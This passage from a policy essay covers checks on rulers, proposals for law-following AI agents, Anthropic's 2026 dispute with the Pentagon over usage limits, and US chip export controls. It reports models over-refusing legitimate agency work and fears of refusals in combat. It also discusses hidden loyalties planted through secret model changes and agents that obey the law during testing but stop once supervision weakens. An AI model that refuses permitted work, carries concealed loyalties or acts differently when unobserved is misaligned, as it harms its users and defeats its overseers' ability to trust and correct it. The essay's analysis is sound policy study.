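A ruler can appoint reviewers who will always agree with him. So several people must be able to stop arrests, and he must not be able to choose, promote or dismiss all of them. Five reviewers from his own office are no more of a check than one. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, Alpha Group's commanders were harder to replace because the plotters needed their unit that same night.

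He can also get a law broad enough to cover the arrests, as Hungary's government did when it had parliament ban Pride. Courts therefore need the power to review the law and the watch list as well as each arrest, and to release people. He can also hide what he is doing, so the system should log every search, including who requested it and why, and send the log to a body outside the ministry, where judges and opposition politicians can inspect it. An agency could keep sensitive details from the public, but not from everyone outside its own chain of command.

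Finally, a ruler can punish those who refuse. Xu went to prison, and Grachev expected a tribunal if the coup succeeded. German law offers soldiers some protection. A soldier who ignores an order that violates human dignity is not guilty of disobedience, and soldiers must not obey an order that would make them commit a crime. Officials who run surveillance systems would need similar protection against dismissal and a safe way to report such orders.

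These requirements have drawbacks. Getting approval from several people takes time, which could be fatal during a terrorist attack, so the law could permit urgent action with a review within a day, as the EU does for live facial recognition. Disobedience can also be harmful, as when police refuse to protect a minority they dislike or officers stage a coup. The law should therefore protect officials only when they refuse unlawful orders, and a court should settle doubtful cases.

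A ruler who already controls the courts can ignore requirements for human participation. These requirements are most useful in countries where an elected leader might try to keep power unlawfully but judges, legislators and civil servants can still resist. They would come too late for Iran unless its political system changed.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

If AI agents replace many officials, one safeguard is to make the agents refuse unlawful orders as well. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that obeys its principal without regard for the law an "AI henchman". It avoids breaking the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal more than the crime would help. A law-following AI is also loyal but refuses to do anything illegal.

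They illustrate the difference with a prison. A warden punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Under US law the prisoner can sue the warden personally, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue it, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff wouldn't be liable because the forged note deceived them, and in some states the government itself is immune, which would leave nobody liable for the same injury.

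O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them the rights of a person, and to bar agents from certain government roles unless they have been shown to follow the law rigorously. They also consider keeping AI agents out of government altogether, but are sceptical because citizens would miss out on better services, governments may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals might not hold back. Their proposal relies on current models' ability to read and reason about ordinary legal language, so programmers would not have to translate each statute into code.

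The idea of law-following AI is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant to record a consensus. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds a partial precedent for duties without personhood in Spanish law, which recognises certain entities that have no legal personality. But she doubts that developers can make AI agents obey the law lastingly, because an agent might comply during testing and stop when supervision weakens.

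A political objection remains even if the training works. Whoever trains the agents decides how they interpret the law and which orders they refuse. The 20 Alpha commanders had to be persuaded separately, and the attempt failed. Thousands of copies of one model would mostly respond alike, so their refusal could stop a coup outright, but a secret change to the model could make all of them help carry it out. The trainer might itself be the danger, as in the hidden-loyalty route, or might be a company whose refusals obstruct a lawful, elected government. For example, Anthropic's ban on using its models for mass domestic surveillance limits the state, and voters had no say in it.

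O'Keefe and colleagues argue that training an AI to follow the law is more legitimate than training it to follow its developer's values. This is a good answer to the complaint about unelected companies, since legislatures and courts make the law. The approach gives less protection against a ruler who can change the law. A law-following agent in Budapest might have helped identify people at Pride, unless it concluded that European law overrode the Hungarian ban. An agent that follows only the law would not refuse orders that are legal but cruel, as human officials sometimes do.

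Sharing control over the agents would reduce the risk. A government could buy them from several developers, let outside experts test them for hidden loyalties, and require a court or legislative committee to approve any change to the rules on refusal. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that no single coalition should be able to block every way of regaining control. If an army buys agents from two rival companies but runs both in the same data centre, its operator can disable both, so the second supplier adds little protection. People should also keep some of the work a ruler cannot do without, such as making arrests, guarding prisoners and using force against crowds. As long as enough of them can refuse, a compromised model cannot carry out a takeover by itself.

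## Limits that AI developers set on government customers

Anthropic sold its language model, Claude, to the US military on the condition that nobody use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk and barred it from military systems. Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute and disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

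### What a developer can enforce

A developer can forbid a use in its contract or in a usage policy that the customer accepts. It can also train the model to refuse certain requests, screen requests with separate software, or keep the model on its own servers and cut off customers who break the rules.

Developers lose much of this control when a model moves to a classified network. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how this happens with Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users.

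| Limit | Model on the developer's own servers | Claude Gov on a military network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | The developer can look for breaches | Legally binding, but Anthropic cannot see the prompts |
| Trained refusals | Work | Still work, because they are part of the model |
| Screening software | Can block requests as they arrive | Records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read, and blocks nothing |
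| Access | The developer can cut it off | Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down |

Anthropic's two bans were therefore "a purely contractual limit", in Lin's words. If an agency broke them, Anthropic would have to learn of it from a contractor, a journalist or a whistleblower. It could then go to court or decline to supply the next version. Withholding the next version would give Anthropic some leverage, because nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

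Trained refusals apply more widely, but they are imprecise. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. A model that won't discuss dangerous germs with the public may also refuse the people whose job is to stop an outbreak. Refusals can also fail to prevent misuse. An analyst who wants a file on every member of a protest movement can ask for one summary at a time, and each request on its own may not look like mass surveillance.

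### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

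The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

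The phrase makes the law the only limit on use. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass the Pentagon's reviews, so a use that Anthropic's contract forbade could still be lawful.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The reliability argument could stop applying as models improve, but the concern about surveillance would grow.

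Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that it was a danger to national security, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions, which implied that it was essential to national security.

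Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The air campaign against Iran began the following day, when Claude was still part of Maven.

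The formal designation is dated 3 March. Michael had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo when he emailed Amodei on 4 March about new contract language. He wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
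|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1, on 25 September |

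In San Francisco, Lin found that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had warned in a memo of back doors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. By the summer the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin attributed that distrust to the company's public criticism and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech.

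The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Nothing in the record showed that it had considered less intrusive measures. Its regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, did so instead. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

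Lin ruled only partly in the company's favor. She rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his powers and, MeriTalk reported, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Lin (2026) had said the same in a preliminary order in March.

The D.C. Circuit had already indicated how it might rule when it refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges, who weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judicial interference with military AI during a war.

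In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 act requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He read the key words in their dictionary senses, so to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it skilfully. Under this reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk if it trains its model not to do something the Pentagon wants.

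Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

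Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the neighboring terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" and concluded that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that Congress's own words undercut the majority's reliance on a dictionary.

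The two rulings conflict more over the facts than over the statutes. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, the narrower statute. But Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while Katsas found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The record supports both findings. Hegseth had set his deadline over the contract term, and his announcement three days later attacked the company's "arrogance" and "virtue-signaling".

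The majority's technical premise also deserves some doubt. A new version of Claude could behave in ways the Pentagon doesn't expect, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it. Government lawyers answered at a July hearing that AI models are too large and opaque to evaluate like hardware (Huamani 2026, *Judge*). If so, the same is true of every other developer's models, and Anthropic differed from those developers in insisting on the two bans.

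On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. In early December, Anthropic was still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 act, but the section 3252 designation, the order to contractors and most of the ban at civilian agencies were no longer in effect.

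The government's dealings with Anthropic were not entirely hostile. In April, the company briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency began using it around the same time, according to news reports cited by Lin. But in September, Michael insisted that the Pentagon still classed Anthropic as a risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

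### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. It publicly listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two resemble Anthropic's bans, but the contract language OpenAI published is looser. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy permits some autonomous weapons, so the clause is narrower than the red line.

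OpenAI said that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes to them would not loosen the limits. That could matter because the Pentagon is under orders to rewrite Directive 3000.09. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers.

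OpenAI's technical position is stronger than Anthropic's was. OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its own safety software, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre, so cloud-only access makes some autonomous weapons impractical whatever the contract permits. In an internal memo written on the day his company's rival replaced it, and later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety software "safety theater".

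This arrangement is in tension with the D.C. Circuit's ruling. If a supplier's motives don't matter, a company that can block soldiers' requests as they make them seems to pose a greater statutory risk than one that cannot see the requests. OpenAI is protected because the Pentagon agreed to its terms, but the Pentagon could change its mind.

Google and xAI have said less in public, and their terms are known mainly from press reports. In February 2025 Google removed the pledges in its AI principles not to pursue weapons or surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to classified use for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful operations. A Google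 spokesperson endorsed the same two principles. Press reports said that Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems in February, and they mentioned no exceptions like Anthropic's.

Anthropic's refusal therefore made the Pentagon switch suppliers but did not deprive it of a capable language model. It also pushed OpenAI to explain its own limits in more detail than it might otherwise have.

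### Who should decide

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters elect a president and a Congress to decide, within the law, how the country fights, and nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier could add its own moral conditions, a commander would need to know which uses each supplier objected to, as well as which uses the law forbids.

The practical worry is that a limit could keep soldiers from using a system when they need it in combat. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. But suppose a hundred drones will reach a base in four minutes, and the officer in charge wants software to assign interceptors without her approving each shot. She wouldn't have time to call the company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty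 such limits create. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may keep control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on.

Anthropic's bans were only contract terms, so they could not have stopped that officer's software from working. She might still have hesitated to breach the contract, or her lawyers might have told her in advance not to plan on using Claude this way. A model trained to refuse could fail her more directly, which is the danger Katsas described. The Pentagon can reduce that risk by testing for refusals before a battle, though no test will cover every situation.

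One reply is that "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant. When people had to read the data, the labour required limited how much an agency could do with it. Suppose an analyst needs half an hour to compile a file on one person, and an AI model can do it for ten cents. Files on 260 million adults would take analysts 130 million hours, or a year's work for 65,000 people, but with the model they would cost 26 million dollars. Each purchase and each file might be legal, even though Congress had never voted to allow files on the whole adult population.

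The developer also knows things about the model that the customer doesn't. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft maker that knows a wing will crack above a certain speed should say so. But this argument supports a duty to warn more than a right to forbid. The Pentagon runs its own tests, knows more about combat, and may reasonably accept a risk that the developer would not. The argument also doesn't apply to surveillance, where Anthropic feared that Claude would work too well.

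The right to decline a sale is harder to dispute. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer says that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it. Lin and Thayer, who agree on little else, both accept that either side may decline to do business with the other. The Pentagon replies that declining to buy Claude would not have removed it from contractors' products. Katsas thought the Pentagon was entitled to "a clean break" instead of having to examine every contractor's use. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontractors and that the Pentagon never explained why those rules were not enough.

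On balance, the Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier without these limits, and much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security threat. The label makes it riskier for the next company to refuse, even if it refuses because its product is unsafe. But Anthropic's supporters should not expect too much from company policies, because the government can find another supplier and a future management could drop the limits without asking anyone. Congress could set the same limits for every supplier. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would partly do this for weapons by requiring supervision and a way to intervene, but a rule on buying and analysing Americans' data would need separate legislation.

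### Bans by country and ownership

Developers also refuse some customers altogether. Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking traffic from unsupported countries to its programming interface (API). Chinese customers could still reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which had different terms.

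A Chinese company can get around a ban based on location by opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this gap by adding a restriction based on ownership. The rule covers organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country, wherever they operate, including any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

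These bans apply regardless of how the customer would use the model. A Chinese-owned shipping firm in Singapore can't use Claude to translate invoices, while the Pentagon could use it for almost anything except the two forbidden purposes. The difference makes some sense, because a developer that can't check how a customer uses the model and doesn't trust the customer's promise can only limit that use by refusing the sale. But the rule shuts out many harmless firms, and it doesn't bar customers simply for being in an autocracy. Anthropic serves customers in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and it named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its new investors in the same week that it announced the rule.

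Determined customers can still get around access restrictions. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. Anthropic found the accounts because Claude was running on its own servers, where the company could compare the accounts' behaviour and shut them down.

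Developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, cannot later cut off a user's access. Meta's licence for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download, prohibited military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had nevertheless adapted one of the models into a tool for military intelligence. Meta said the use was unauthorised.

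## How export controls on chips and computing work

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by American companies, above all Nvidia. A government can restrict who buys these chips, whereas nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence and who gets one.

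### An order for 1,000 chips

Suppose a server maker in California receives an order for 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips from a cloud company in Malaysia. The seller has to check whether the H200 is on the US control list, where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and what the buyer will use them for. The answers determine whether the sale needs a licence and, if so, whether BIS starts by presuming it should refuse one.

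The H200 is on the list because its computing power is far above the limit. The rules also depend on the destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Belarus. D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, and D:4 covers those that raise concerns about missile technology. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) required a licence to send advanced chips to any of these groups, except to countries such as Israel that are also on a list of close partners. Applications would face a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau, and a presumption of approval for the others.

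The country groups reflect arms embargoes and weapons risks more than how rulers treat their own people. Turkmenistan is in D:1, so under the 2023 rule a seller needed a licence to send advanced chips there but could expect to get one. Malaysia is in none of the three groups, but since 19 November 2026 most sales of advanced chips to Malaysia have also needed a licence.

If a Malaysian company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, the seller needs a licence to supply it with advanced chips, wherever they are going, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS introduced this requirement in 2023 because Chinese companies could otherwise set up data centres abroad and train their models there.

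The seller must also ask what its products will be used for. It can't supply a weapons programme or a military intelligence service in an embargoed country, and it needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out may count as knowing.

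| Buyer of 1,000 H200s shipped from the United States | Licence needed? | Starting point for BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary of an American company | No, if the seller reports the sale | None |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes | Denial |
| Malaysian data centre that will rent most of the chips to Chinese companies | Yes | Case by case |
| Company in China | Yes | Case by case if the seller meets certain conditions, otherwise denial |
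| Company in Russia | Yes | Denial |

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its rules for exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies abroad. A company in Shanghai therefore has a better chance of getting H200s than its own subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur. BIS gave no reason for the difference.

BIS also restricts buyers by name. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on its Entity List, often even for ordinary goods. In October 2023 BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, a total of 13 entities, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A listed company can keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies,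 but it suspended this rule six weeks later during a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS prolonged it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and US law would not normally cover a sale from Taiwan to China. The foreign direct product rule extends US control to foreign goods made with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on American machines and design software, so the rule lets the US government restrict sales of almost all AI chips, whoever designs them.

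A factory may not know who an order is really for. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside a processor from Huawei, which had been on the Entity List since 2019. BIS responded in January 2025 by telling factories to presume that an advanced chip needs a licence unless the company that designed or packaged it meets certain conditions.

### Measuring a chip

Most of the limits depend on total processing performance (TPP):

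TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip can work with several bit lengths, the rules use its highest TPP.

Data sheets often advertise a speed that the chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the data. BIS ignores this extra speed, but some published comparisons are misleading because they include it for only one chip. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, at 296 trillion, and concluded that the H200 was 13 times as fast. Only the H200 figure assumed skipped zeros. Without them,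 the H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 6.7 times as many as the H20.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Compared with the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Just below the 2,400 limit |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Above 4,800 but below the 21,000 ceiling for case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | Above 4,800 but just below 21,000 |
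| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | Above both |

The H200 and Blackwell results agree with Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU*, which gives the H200 a TPP of about 16,000 and puts the Blackwell chip at 7.5 times the 4,800 limit.

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest category. To stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones, the 2023 rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is in the strictest category if its density is at least 5.92. The minimums for a less strict category are a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

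Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Dividing that by its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, which is below 3.2.

TPP measures only calculation. A chip answering users' questions often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating. The H20 can fetch up to 4,000 gigabytes per second, not far below the H200's 4,800, so it was much more useful for running models than its TPP suggested. To account for this, BIS added a limit on memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes per second to the conditions for selling to China in January 2026.

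A chip's TPP also depends on how many bits are used for each number in its calculations. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), by IFP, a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, says that the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, works three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore one and a half times as high at 4 bits, although most developers didn't yet train models with 4-bit numbers.

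### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) began the current controls on 7 October 2022. Its stated aim was to stop exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. The bureau gave companies almost no notice because Chinese buyers could have used a delay to stockpile equipment.

The 2022 limits covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers trained models on it without significant problems. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test and added one for performance density, and Nvidia responded with the H20. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more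 countries and to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions meant to ease sales to trusted destinations, and would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. Many countries would have received a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H200s. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a country could have doubled its quota by giving the United States certain assurances.

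Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the framework had moved the license requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a different part of the regulations, so it was unclear whether that requirement still applied. BIS did not settle the question until June 2026, when it confirmed that the requirement was still in force, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

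Policy on Nvidia's H20 chip changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it promised to grant licences, and officials argued that it was better for Chinese developers to depend on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to IFP.

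That autumn President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China a cut-down Blackwell chip, the B30A, which IFP (2025) estimated would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20. But in December he said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. He called the payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). IFP had just pointed out that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI computing clusters mainly used the H200's generation of chips.

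The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this decision into practice on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The seller must show, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips;
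- exports of the product to China will not exceed half of what US customers have received, measured in TPP;
- the buyer will keep military and other prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from each shipment.

The cap is generous for a popular chip. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could seek licences to send 300,000 to China. That is six times the basic quota that the diffusion framework would have given a friendly country. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, with 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes for each application. That seems very little time for a company to document its customer's physical security and list every remote user that is based in, or has an owner in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

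The rule's stated purpose was to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The 2022 rule had also aimed to protect American leadership, by keeping advanced chips away from China. The law gives BIS wide discretion, so a change in White House policy can reverse the presumption for the same chip, buyer and use.

### Renting instead of buying

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H200 chip could still rent access to one over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated the opinion in 2014. It made some sense because the hardware did not move, but a company can train a model without owning the hardware.

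The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap. BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Sellers need a licence if they know a data centre will give companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in D:5 countries or Macau access to a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined 12 million TPP in one data centre or several linked ones. About 758 H200s or 333 B200s would reach it. That is small by current standards. In mid-2025, the H100s and H200s in xAI's Colossus data centre totalled more than 260 times that amount.

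The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. An operator that starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for another purpose. An operator that was already doing so before the rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many BIS approves. The threshold limits how much computing power each data centre or linked group may supply, but not how much a Chinese developer may use in total. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) welcomes the rule but overstates it by describing it as prohibiting China from renting large quantities of chips.

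BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses posts on social media, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption protects a lot of ordinary business, but a data centre may be able to use the same chips to train other models. To check for this, the operator would have to monitor the customer's work, which the customer may resist for good commercial reasons.

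The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means that buyers or resellers pass the chips on to someone who is not allowed to buy them. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the seller reports the sales, but they are still subject to the restriction on renting to Chinese companies. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules. The rule gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that applies to factories such as TSMC, and it formally repeals the diffusion framework.

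The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". BIS may struggle to punish companies that believed remote access was not an export, because it told them so for 17 years.

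### Machines that make chips

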